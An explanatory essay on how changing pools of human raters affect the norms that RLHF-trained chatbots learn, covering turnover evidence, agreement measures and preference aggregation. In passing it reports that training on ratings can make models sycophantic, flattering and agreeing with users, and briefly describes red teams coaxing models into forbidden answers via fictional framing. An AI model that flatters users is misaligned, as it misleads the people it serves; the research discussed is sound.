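# Keeping normative judgments consistent when the pool of human raters keeps changing

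## Who judges what an AI system says, and how often do those people change?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a language model, a program that first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. This stage gives the model fluency and a great deal of information, but it does not settle how the model should answer someone who wants flattery, or instructions for something dangerous. Companies therefore train the model further, and much of the material they use consists of human judgments that one answer is better than another or that a reply broke a rule. Each judgment applies a norm, a standard of what an AI system should or should not do, whether or not anyone has written the norm down.

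The people who judge what an AI system says change as contracts end, workers find other jobs, and companies decide they want doctors instead of generalists. If the new raters see the same cases differently, a model's standard can change without anyone choosing to change it. Courts have long had a similar problem, since different judges sit on different cases and all of them eventually retire. How serious the problem is for AI depends first on who the raters are and how long they stay.

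### Raters, red teams and policy panels

Raters do most of the judging. They compare a model's answers, score them or decide whether an answer broke a rule. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, then rate and critique the replies. Part of their task is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less prone to flatter and agree with users) and to stop it from presenting itself as if it were a person. Neither goal comes with a set of correct answers. Sensible people disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery, so the ratings depend partly on who gives them. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

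Companies call these workers evaluators, experts or AI tutors, and the job often includes writing text or labelling video as well as judging. They come from a wide range of professions. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features a reporter who has done such work for Meta.

Members of a red team instead try to make the model misbehave. They might coax it into explaining how to build a weapon, or disguise a forbidden request as fiction. Some are employees, and others are outside specialists or paid members of the public. They use their judgment both to choose what to attack and to decide whether the result counts as a failure. A company can then use the failures as training material or delay a release because of them. If no member of the team thinks to look for a particular harm, it may go unrecorded.

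Policy panels write the standards or apply them to hard cases, and their members may be staff, outside advisers or both. Here, a panel is the small group that decides a particular case, and the pool is everyone a company can draw on for raters or panel members at a given time. A policy panel is usually much smaller than a pool of raters, so replacing one member can matter more.

Policy writers influence the model mostly through the raters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the company buying ratings and the firm supplying them first agree on instructions, in long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The raters then apply those instructions as they understand them.

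### From a rater's screen to the model's behaviour

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan that depends on a loan the bank has already refused, and asks for an opinion. A rater sees two answers side by side. Answer A calls the plan exciting and suggests a name for the company. Answer B points out the problem with the loan and says little that is kind.

The rater marks a preference between two answers on a scale. Lambert describes a typical scale as having five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects, including Anthropic's, used eight points, which forces a choice because there is no midpoint. The strength of the preference is usually discarded at the next step, because training commonly uses only which answer won. The resulting record contains the user's request, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason. Both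 answers may have been wrong, since, as Lambert stresses, the chosen one only had to beat the alternative shown.

The company collects many such records and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and produces a score. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, which merges the choices of many raters into one scale. The chatbot's model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If enough raters preferred the blunt reply about the loan, bluntness raises the score, and the finished model becomes blunter with users whose conversations no rater read.

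Training on ratings can also teach a model preferences that nobody intended to collect. Lambert lists several biases that can pass from raters to models, including sycophancy and a preference for answers that are long or that merely begin well. He notes that many of these are things a company would not think to cover in its instructions. Raters therefore contribute their own preferences as well as their reading of the guidelines, and a company that replaces its raters may change those preferences even if the guidelines stay the same.

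A rater's judgments stay in the data after the rater leaves. A reward model trained on a year of records learns from the choices of every cohort that year (a cohort is the raters who worked during one period), but the three-part record doesn't show which cohort made each choice. Models differ in how they write, so raters should ideally compare answers from the model in training or a close relative. Each new model therefore needs new comparisons, and the company cannot collect them just once. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, a model from Meta. A company that returns to the market for each stage might not get the same raters back.

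Besides paid raters, such data comes from users, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in applications, and increasingly from AI graders, which are models that judge outputs in place of a human rater. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

### Ordinary turnover

Raters may leave one at a time and similar people may replace them, or a company may decide to hire a different sort of person or buy its ratings from a different supplier. These kinds of turnover differ in how much they change the pool's mix of views, backgrounds and expertise, and in how likely anyone is to notice.

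The one careful measurement of ordinary rater departures is old. It covers Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, including labelling data. For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted a 30-second survey there every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. They paid five cents per response and let each worker answer at most once in 30 days. The survey drew 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

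Researchers estimated the number of workers on the platform with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use for animals they cannot count directly. An ecologist catches some animals, marks and releases them, and later checks what share of a new catch is marked. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the survey. In June, 2,828 did, and 593 of them, or about 21 percent, had also answered in April. Those 593 are the equivalent of marked animals, so their share suggests that the April group was about 21 percent of everyone on the platform, which puts the total at about 13,400 people.

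That calculation is right only if nobody left between April and June, but some people did. When Difallah and colleagues compared months that were further apart, they found less overlap and a larger estimated population, as expected if workers were leaving. They therefore fitted a constant departure rate to the data and found that half of the workers would be gone after 404 days, though their summary gives a looser figure of 12 to 18 months. At the fitted rate, fewer than a third of the workers present on a given day would still be there two years later. New workers arrived about as fast as old ones left, so the pool stayed roughly the same size.

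The population estimate needed a large correction because some workers took the survey repeatedly and most hardly ever did. The corrected estimate is that at least 100,000 people, and perhaps nearly 180,000, were available over the 28 months. But the estimated departure rate changed little in a separate model that let groups of workers differ in how often they took part. That rate still assumes that every worker is equally likely to quit at any time, which cannot be quite right.

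The mix of workers also changed, and much faster. About 45 percent of respondents were in the United States at 10:00 UTC, compared with about 90 percent at midnight UTC. The raw numbers somewhat overstate the share of workers in India, who took the survey more readily than others. Someone who posted a batch of tasks at each of those times could have drawn on two quite different groups of people, even if no worker had quit.

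The 404-day figure is not a reliable estimate of how long AI raters typically stay today. Mechanical Turk was an open marketplace, and the survey ended years before ChatGPT existed. AI companies now buy much of their rating work through firms that recruit and check the workers. The figure also measures time on a platform, and a person can leave one rating project while staying available for others, so time on a single project may well be shorter.

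More recent evidence is patchier. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. The sample is small, and both organizations campaign on behalf of these workers. Still, low pay and idle hours are good reasons to leave, though they don't show how many workers do. The survey also bears on newcomers, since 87 percent of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

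Some raters leave because their employers remove them. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI to do it. He gives no total, but one contractor thought that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Some projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Two of his sources worked for Mercor, which supplies AI companies with such workers. Mercor told him that it removes a person from a project immediately once it confirms AI use.

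It is unclear how reliably this sorts people. On at least one project, a second layer of contractors checks the first. The checkers are told not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously quick work. Presumably some honest raters who naturally write this way are removed too.

These dismissals count as ordinary turnover, since nothing in Cox's account suggests that OpenAI or its suppliers then set out to recruit a different kind of person. But a pool's judgments can be unsteady even when its membership stays the same. Until the dismissal, the company was mistaking an AI's output for a human judgment. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose.

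### Hiring different people, or buying from a different firm

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, supplies the clearest example of a deliberate change. On Friday, September 12, 2025, it laid off at least 500 of its AI tutors, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, which drew on reporting by Business Insider. That was a third of the team, which fell from about 1,500 people to about 1,000. It had been growing quickly until then. By the account in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, xAI had added about 700 people since February, so nearly half of the tutors may have been there for seven months or less.

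On Thursday night xAI asked the tutors to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine, with a deadline the next morning, and more than 200 did. On Friday night it told the people it was dismissing that it no longer needed most generalists. It would pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30, but they lost access to the company's systems at once, so they had no obvious chance to pass on whatever they had worked out among themselves about difficult cases. At the same time, xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

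From the start of 2026 xAI recruited specialists including accountants, scientists and comedians, but by early June it had paused this hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Recruiters could not keep up with the applicants, and insiders did not expect the pause to be permanent, according to Bhowmik's summary of Bloomberg's reporting in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026). Further layoffs in March had reached beyond the training team, and two people who led specialist training had left.

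Within a week of the pause, xAI put an engineer from the satellite service Starlink in charge of the whole team. The team then included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). xAI had promised a tenfold increase without giving a starting number, so it is hard to say whether it kept the promise. The company evidently still planned to hire tutors in large numbers at some point after its merger with SpaceX. An undated SpaceXAI job advertisement, *Onboarding & Training Specialist*, is for someone to take every new tutor from job offer through initial training, so that the team can grow fast.

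xAI chose to change its tutors' expertise. It is much less clear that it chose to change their norms. A tax accountant whom a company hires to improve answers about tax also brings opinions on how blunt an answer should be and which jokes go too far, and those opinions can enter the data whenever the accountant compares two replies. The tutors' work extends well beyond such comparisons, so the 500 dismissals do not mean that Grok lost 500 raters in the narrow sense.

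Most of xAI's rivals use contractors from outside firms instead of employing raters themselves, as Bloomberg Law notes. This makes a more abrupt change possible, because a laboratory that switches firms can replace every rater at once, along with the managers who explain the instructions to them. It may switch for reasons unrelated to norms, such as price. Lambert describes a market in which suppliers favour their biggest customers and have repeatedly failed to deliver until a customer threatened legal or financial action.

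Even with a single supplier, the work comes in bursts. In Lambert's account, a typical contract runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The early weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. A small contract costs about $500,000. Suppliers such as Mercor employ many raters at once. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Raters hired for such short orders may form a cohort that lasts weeks, whereas workers on Mechanical Turk stayed for about a year. The supplier may also send the same people to the next order, but buyers generally don't publish whether it did.

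Laboratories publish very little about who rates their models or for how long. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose makers have released all of this data along with the methods they used to collect it. Workers can rarely provide the missing information. Cox kept his sources anonymous because they were not allowed to talk to the press, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity complain of restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, job advertisements and news of layoffs, which reveal sudden changes more reliably than gradual ones.

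All of this is evidence of turnover, but not evidence that Grok or ChatGPT applied a different standard afterwards. To show that, a company would need to have the departing and arriving raters judge the same cases, then train a model on each set of judgments. None of the accounts of xAI or OpenAI includes such a comparison.

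## What does it mean for a changing pool of raters to judge consistently?

Even if a company has its departing and arriving raters judge the same cases, it still has to decide what to look for in the results. A pool judges consistently when similar cases get similar judgments, no matter who is rating. If the spring raters mark down a gushing reply about a doomed business plan as flattery, and the autumn raters approve of a similar reply, the pool is inconsistent. Drift is an unplanned change over time in how raters judge the same kind of case.

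Consistency is different from accuracy, which means closeness to a correct standard. One cohort after another could approve the same bad medical advice. Consistency across cohorts is also different from agreement within one, because people who work at the same time may share a trainer and an interpretation of the guidelines, and the pool may lose both when they leave. A rater who gives the same verdict on the same answer every month is stable, but that does little to keep the pool consistent once the rater has left.

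Researchers who study the reliability of human judgments have long made similar distinctions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Klaus Krippendorff's division of reliability into stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Researchers test stability by giving people the same items again later, reproducibility by comparing people with each other, and accuracy by comparing them with a given standard. Consistency across cohorts is a demanding form of reproducibility because the people being compared may never have worked at the same time.

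Two chatbot replies almost never match word for word, so somebody has to judge which differences matter when deciding whether two cases are alike, and raters may disagree about that too. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to give different raters identical items, but a pool could judge those consistently and still treat near-identical cases differently.

### Why a verdict changes

A verdict can change because the raters are different, because the same raters have changed, or because a company has decided to change the norm. These causes can easily occur together, as they did in a small project that *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes. Three people judged whether news articles and Reddit posts contained stigma about mental illness. In the second round, all three were experienced, and they agreed on 62 percent of 120 texts. A psychology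 PhD student then replaced a psychology professor, and in the third round the three raters agreed on only 39 percent of 150 texts. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7 percent of those texts, while the returning raters found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent.

The newcomer may not explain the whole drop, because the third round also introduced new texts and a rule against counting texts that merely discussed or criticized stigma. Comparing the three raters within that round is fairer, because they all read the same texts under the same rule. The two returning raters agreed with each other about as often as before (69 percent, compared with 68), so neither the texts nor the rule seems to have disrupted their shared standard. Perhaps they had learned a narrower idea of stigma in the earlier rounds. One replacement can't show how newcomers behave in general, and we don't know how the professor would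 have judged the new texts.

To find out whether raters who stay are changing, a researcher has to have the same people label the same items more than once. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) uses this design. The same people labelled social influence techniques in the same texts before and after their main batch of work, and the researchers measured each person's agreement with their own earlier labels. Turnover can't explain any difference between the two sets of labels. But low agreement can't be used to tell whether a rater has learned, which a company would welcome, or has gradually let their standards slip.

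When a company deliberately changes a norm, the raters' verdicts should change with it. A dated record of the decision distinguishes this change from drift.

### Bias and noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, imagine teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, where each person fires one shot with a shared rifle. One team's shots cluster around the bull's-eye. Another team's shots land systematically off target, which is bias. Noise is scatter, the extent to which the shots miss each other. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the equation that connects the two and calls it "completely trivial" but extremely important:

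mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the correct harm score for an answer is 50, and three raters give it 60, 70 and 80. Their errors are 10, 20 and 30, and the average of the squared errors is about 467. The bias is the average error, 20, which squares to 400. The errors differ from that average by -10, 0 and 10, so the squared noise, which is the average of the squared differences, is about 67, and adding it to the squared bias gives the total of about 467.

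Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* divides noise further. Some raters are harsher than others across the board (level noise). Raters also treat particular kinds of case in their own way, so that one is strict about medical advice and easy on cruel jokes, and another the reverse (pattern noise). And the same rater may judge the same answer differently on Monday and on Friday (occasion noise). Counting occasion noise separately from the lasting patterns, the squares add up again:

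noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Occasion noise exists even if nobody leaves. Level noise becomes a difference between cohorts when raters are replaced, and that difference tends to be smaller for larger cohorts. Suppose raters' overall severity varies with a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, and a company draws two cohorts at random from the same population. The typical gap between the cohorts' average severity is then 15 × √(2/n) points, where n is the size of each cohort. That is about 12 points for panels of three and about 1.2 for cohorts of 300. Ordinary turnover could therefore change a small policy panel's average severity substantially while hardly changing that of a large rater pool.

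This protection disappears if the newcomers come from a different population, as when a company dismisses generalists and hires specialists. The specialists may be more or less severe on average, and if they are, hiring more of them makes a shift in judgments more certain. Even with a large pool, the judgment of an individual case can depend on who rates it, since a company may send each case to just one or two raters.

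The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for AI raters as well as for the underwriters among whom Kahneman noticed the problem. He suspected that noise is often a worse source of error than bias, but that is a claim about how people judge, and it may not hold for AI raters. Bias is also defined relative to a correct answer, and there is no answer key for flattery. But a company can measure consistency without first settling what the right norm is, by checking how much raters' judgments scatter and whether they shift from one team to the next.

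### A hundred borderline answers

Suppose a spring cohort and an autumn cohort judge the same 100 borderline answers. Each spring rater condemns 40, and each autumn rater condemns 55. Within each cohort, any two raters agree on 90 of the answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement corrected for chance, is about 0.8 in both cohorts, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A manager who checked only agreement within the current cohort would not notice that the autumn raters were stricter.

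If the spring raters condemn 40 of 100 answers and the autumn raters condemn 55, the autumn raters might be condemning the same 40 answers and 15 more. They would then have the same idea of what is bad and a lower threshold for it. But the two groups might have only 25 condemned answers in common. The autumn raters would then pass 15 answers that the spring raters condemned, and condemn 30 that the spring raters passed. The condemnation rate rises by 15 points in both cases, but the groups disagree about 15 answers in the first and 45 in the second.

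If each cohort had judged a different batch of 100 answers, the manager could not be sure that the raters had changed, because the autumn batch might have been worse. This is why each new cohort judges some of the same cases again, called anchor items.

### Comparing agreement between pools with agreement inside them

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, devised a measure that tells the two versions apart. They take every pair of judgments in which both people judged the same item but came from different pools, X and Y. Their cross-kappa is

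κₓ(X, Y) = 1 − dₒ(X, Y) / dₑ(X, Y)

Here dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of those pairs in which the two judgments differ. The expected disagreement, dₑ, is the share that would differ if each judgment from X were paired with judgments from Y on any item. (For numerical scores, both are average squared differences instead of shares.) A cross-kappa of 0 means that the pools agree no more than they would by chance.

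Raters who disagree a lot among themselves will also disagree with outsiders, and that alone does not make the pools different. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the agreement inside the pools, where IRR (inter-rater reliability) is the ordinary kappa within each:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / (√IRR_X × √IRR_Y)

In the version where the autumn raters merely have a lower threshold, dₒ is 0.15 and dₑ is 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.55, or 0.51, so κₓ is about 0.71 and the normalised figure about 0.89. When 45 verdicts differ, κₓ falls to 0.12 and the normalised figure to 0.15. The measure separates a change of threshold from a change in which answers raters consider bad, partly because a change of threshold lowers it only a little. The normalised figure is still 0.89 when the autumn raters condemn over a third more answers, so anyone who uses it to watch for drift should look at the condemnation rates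 too.

Wong and colleagues applied the measure to nearly four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same platform and template to say which of 30 emotions each video showed.

| Emotion | Pools | Agreement inside each pool | κₓ | Normalised κₓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
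| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.02, 0.13 | 0.11 | 2.15 |

For sadness, raters agreed across the two cities almost as well as within them. For contentment, agreement among the Kuala Lumpur raters exceeded 0.6, a common threshold for publishing such data, and the Mexico City raters agreed moderately well, but agreement between the cities was no better than chance. Each pool had its own idea of what contentment looks like. The normalisation helps with awe, where low agreement between the cities mostly reflects low agreement within them. The normalised figure should not exceed 1, but it does for shame because Mexico City's raters hardly agreed at all, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a meaningless result.

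These pools were in different places rather than successive cohorts, and recognizing an emotion is not the same as applying a norm. Wong and colleagues do propose a use close to turnover, in which new raters extend an old dataset. A high normalised figure and similar agreement within each group of raters would then be grounds for confidence that the new data continue the old. They did not test this, and they left confidence intervals to later work, so it is unclear how large a drop should worry a company.

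In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) applied cross-replication reliability to judgments about AI. In one of their datasets, 104 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Their index divides the agreement within a group of raters by that group's agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. To check whether a value could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters and see how often the shuffled data give an equally extreme result. The method doesn't require the groups to be demographic, so a company could shuffle cohort labels instead, provided that both cohorts had judged the same items.

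### Is there a stable judgment to preserve?

All of this assumes that raters have judgments to be consistent about. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that they always do, and distinguish several things besides a real preference that can produce a rating. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on raters' judgments.)

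A rater may have no view and answer only because the task demands it. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random replies when asked the same political question months apart. Or a rater may form a view on the spot, from whatever the question makes prominent. In support of this, *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people's ethical judgments of treatments can reverse when researchers ask for them differently. Finally, raters may read the question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and each applies that meaning faithfully.

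The distinction matters for turnover. If the old raters had no view, a company loses nothing when they leave, and training newcomers to match them would waste effort. If they formed their views on the spot, keeping the wording and layout of the task fixed may help more than keeping the same people. Differences in how raters interpret a term are the easiest to miss, because each rater passes every test of stability. A new cohort that interprets "helpful" differently could change the norm while appearing reliable.

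Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had scored exactly the same exchange at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as no view and 14 as views formed on the spot. Most of the rest looked like carelessness. But they chose the 44 because the scores conflicted, so the proportions do not show how common each problem is among ratings in general. The classification also relied on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange, so it isn't surprising that every conflict over a greeting or a thank-you was classed as no view.

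The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), is about harm. In it, 100 people scored the same 150 requests to an AI, many of them borderline, from 0 to 100. Nobody scored a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for requests that seemed to them to ask for the same thing in different words. On three such pairs, 71 percent of the differences were 15 points or less, but 17 percent were over 30. One person gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may have disagreed. On average they scored the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so many of them evidently saw, or felt, some difference.

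They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the spread of each rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. They counted a wide spread within themes as inconsistency. According to the paper's summary, filtering out highly inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

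The details support a weaker claim. The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who were stricter, and the less consistent half. Since all of them scored the same requests, removing one half would move the average by roughly half the gap, or 6.6 points. The verdicts come from simulations that drew five raters at a time and took the majority. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two. Some verdicts would presumably change between any two draws of five raters, and the paper gives no baseline for that.

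The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. Li and colleagues designed their requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a rater who carefully separates a mild request about self-harm from a grave one will have a wider spread of scores, and look less consistent, than one who scores every request on the theme near 100. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. On average, raters' scores varied less within themes than in random sets, which suggests that most raters were following some pattern of their own.

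Still, a company that removes raters for inconsistency by this measure would end up with a stricter pool, at least on data like these. It might think it had only removed noise when it had also changed the standard the pool applies. Screening raters at hiring would not easily avoid the problem, since demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering makes a better reward model.

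A true retest gives more encouraging results. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people departed from their usual answer at most 1 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient. When opinion was divided, they did so 12 to 14 percent of the time, and more often when they found the choice hard.

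The most divided case split the answers 53 to 47. If each participant had answered by tossing a coin, their more frequent answer would have come up about 59 percent of the time over 20 repetitions, but it came up 86 percent of the time. So most participants had a view, and they disagreed with each other much more than with themselves. These cases involved kidney patients rather than chatbot replies, and two weeks is short compared with the months over which a pool turns over. But if raters behave this way on borderline answers, replacing them can change the verdict even though each of them is fairly steady.

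## How does the mix of raters enter the trained model, and how much does it matter?

Training reduces thousands of judgments to one scale of scores, so a new rater's opinions can be lost before they affect the finished chatbot. A cohort's influence depends on how many comparisons it made, which answers it compared and how the company handles disagreement. On a question that divides raters, a small change in the mix can reverse the model's behaviour. In experiments with real raters, though, most differences between groups have had modest effects on average.

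### How two cohorts become one score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that a rater will choose each half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under the formula. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

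The formula uses one set of scores for all raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is hidden context, and so is the date if preferences vary from month to month. Training therefore treats two cohorts with opposite views the same as one undecided cohort.

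Take again the user whose business plan depends on a loan the bank has refused. Suppose reply A is blunt about the loan and reply B makes the same point more gently. In the spring cohort 70 percent of raters prefer A, and in the autumn cohort 40 percent do. If q is the spring cohort's share of the comparisons, the pooled share that favours A is

0.7q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.3q

This is above one half only when q is above one third. The table shows the effect on the scores and on a chatbot that gave each reply half of the time before training.

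| Spring cohort's share of comparisons | Pooled preference for A | r(A) − r(B) | How often the trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 0.85 | over 99% |
| One half | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| One quarter | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| None | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

The last column is an idealized calculation. Companies commonly penalize the chatbot for moving away from its starting model, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), and the table uses β = 0.1. When the spring cohort's share falls from one half to one quarter, the raters' preference for A drops by 7.5 points, but the chatbot's use of A drops by about 61. A stronger penalty would make the chatbot's drop smaller. In practice, the scores of similar answers also move together,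 so the ratings of one pair of replies rarely determine the outcome alone.

Deployed models seem to consistently favor one answer where people are split. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models about 2,300 dilemmas of the kind users bring to a chatbot, and sampled 20 replies to each. Where human raters divided about evenly between two courses of action, a model's replies agreed with each other more than 91 percent of the time on average. Models from different companies agreed at least 83 percent of the time. The researchers told the models to commit to one option, and they did not test whether training on ratings caused the uniformity. But if a model gives nearly everyone the same answer to a question that divides people, it matters a good deal which answer a slight majority of raters prefer.

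The share q is measured in comparisons, so a few raters who work long hours can outweigh many who do a little. It also depends on what the company does with old data. Keeping old comparisons slows the effect of turnover, whether that effect is good or bad. If the spring cohort left 10,000 comparisons and the company keeps them all, the autumn cohort must add more than 20,000 before reply B takes the lead. If the company uses only new comparisons for its next model, B leads at once.

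### When the majority's favourite loses

With three or more answers, the one that a clear majority of raters prefers may still not rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. For chatbot replies, the Borda count amounts to the average probability that a rater prefers the reply to one of the others.

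If a reply won more comparisons than the Bradley-Terry formula predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins. When raters compare all pairs equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank replies by total wins.

Now add reply C, which gushes about the plan. A share p of the raters value candour and rank the replies A, B, C. The others value kindness and rank them B, C, A. The Borda counts are

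BC(A) = (p + p) / 2 = p

BC(B) = ((1 − p) + 1) / 2 = 1 − p/2

BC(C) = ((1 − p) + 0) / 2 = (1 − p)/2

If a share p of raters rank A first, A scores p and B scores 1 − p/2, so A comes first only if p exceeds two thirds. When p is 60 percent, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so B wins although most raters prefer A to either alternative. The fitted scores then imply that a rater would choose A over B only 42 percent of the time.

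Suppose turnover reduces the share of raters who value candour from 70 percent to 60 percent. The chatbot becomes gentler, although most raters still want it to be blunt. That might be a good result, since everyone ranks the gentle reply first or second. But it happens only because the gushing reply was among the options. If raters had compared only the blunt and gentle replies, the blunt one would have needed just over half of the votes to win. If the model had produced three slightly different gushing replies, the blunt one would have needed more than four fifths.

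*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, treats such near-copies as a particular problem for language models, which can easily word the same answer in many ways. So when a company brings in a new model and new raters at the same time, a change in the scores may come from the new model's replies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that reweighting the comparisons can reduce the effect of near-copies.

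Borda counts also reward tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 percent who want the blunt reply pretended to prefer the gushing one to the gentle one, the gentle reply's count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and the blunt one would win. This would take some coordination, and most raters probably don't know which answers could win.

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A real reward model can't set every score separately, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that learned scores can still contradict majority preferences, even when raters compare every pair equally often. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with showing that the trained model follows majority preferences if only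 one person labels each pair. But the "majority" for each pair is then presumably just that one person, so this result would not guarantee that the model follows most of the pool.

A different training method would follow the majority in this example. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses Nash learning from human feedback, which works directly with the win rates between answers instead of first turning them into scores. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model trained this way would pick the blunt reply whenever p exceeded one half. The fall from 70 to 60 percent would then have no effect, but a fall from 55 to 45 percent would make the model stop picking the blunt reply. How much the same turnover matters therefore depends on the training method.

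### Strong and weak preferences

Comparisons show which answer a rater preferred, but little about how much the difference mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 percent of users prefer answers without this information, training removes it. But if each of those users would lose one unit of benefit from reading it and each of the others would gain ten, including it would raise the average benefit by 1.2 units.

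The same paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, however many it has. It also proves that the learned order matches the order of average benefit if disagreement is random and has the same pattern for every answer. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when raters are merely noisy. It becomes risky when a particular group cares about a particular kind of answer, and then it matters whether that group is still in the pool.

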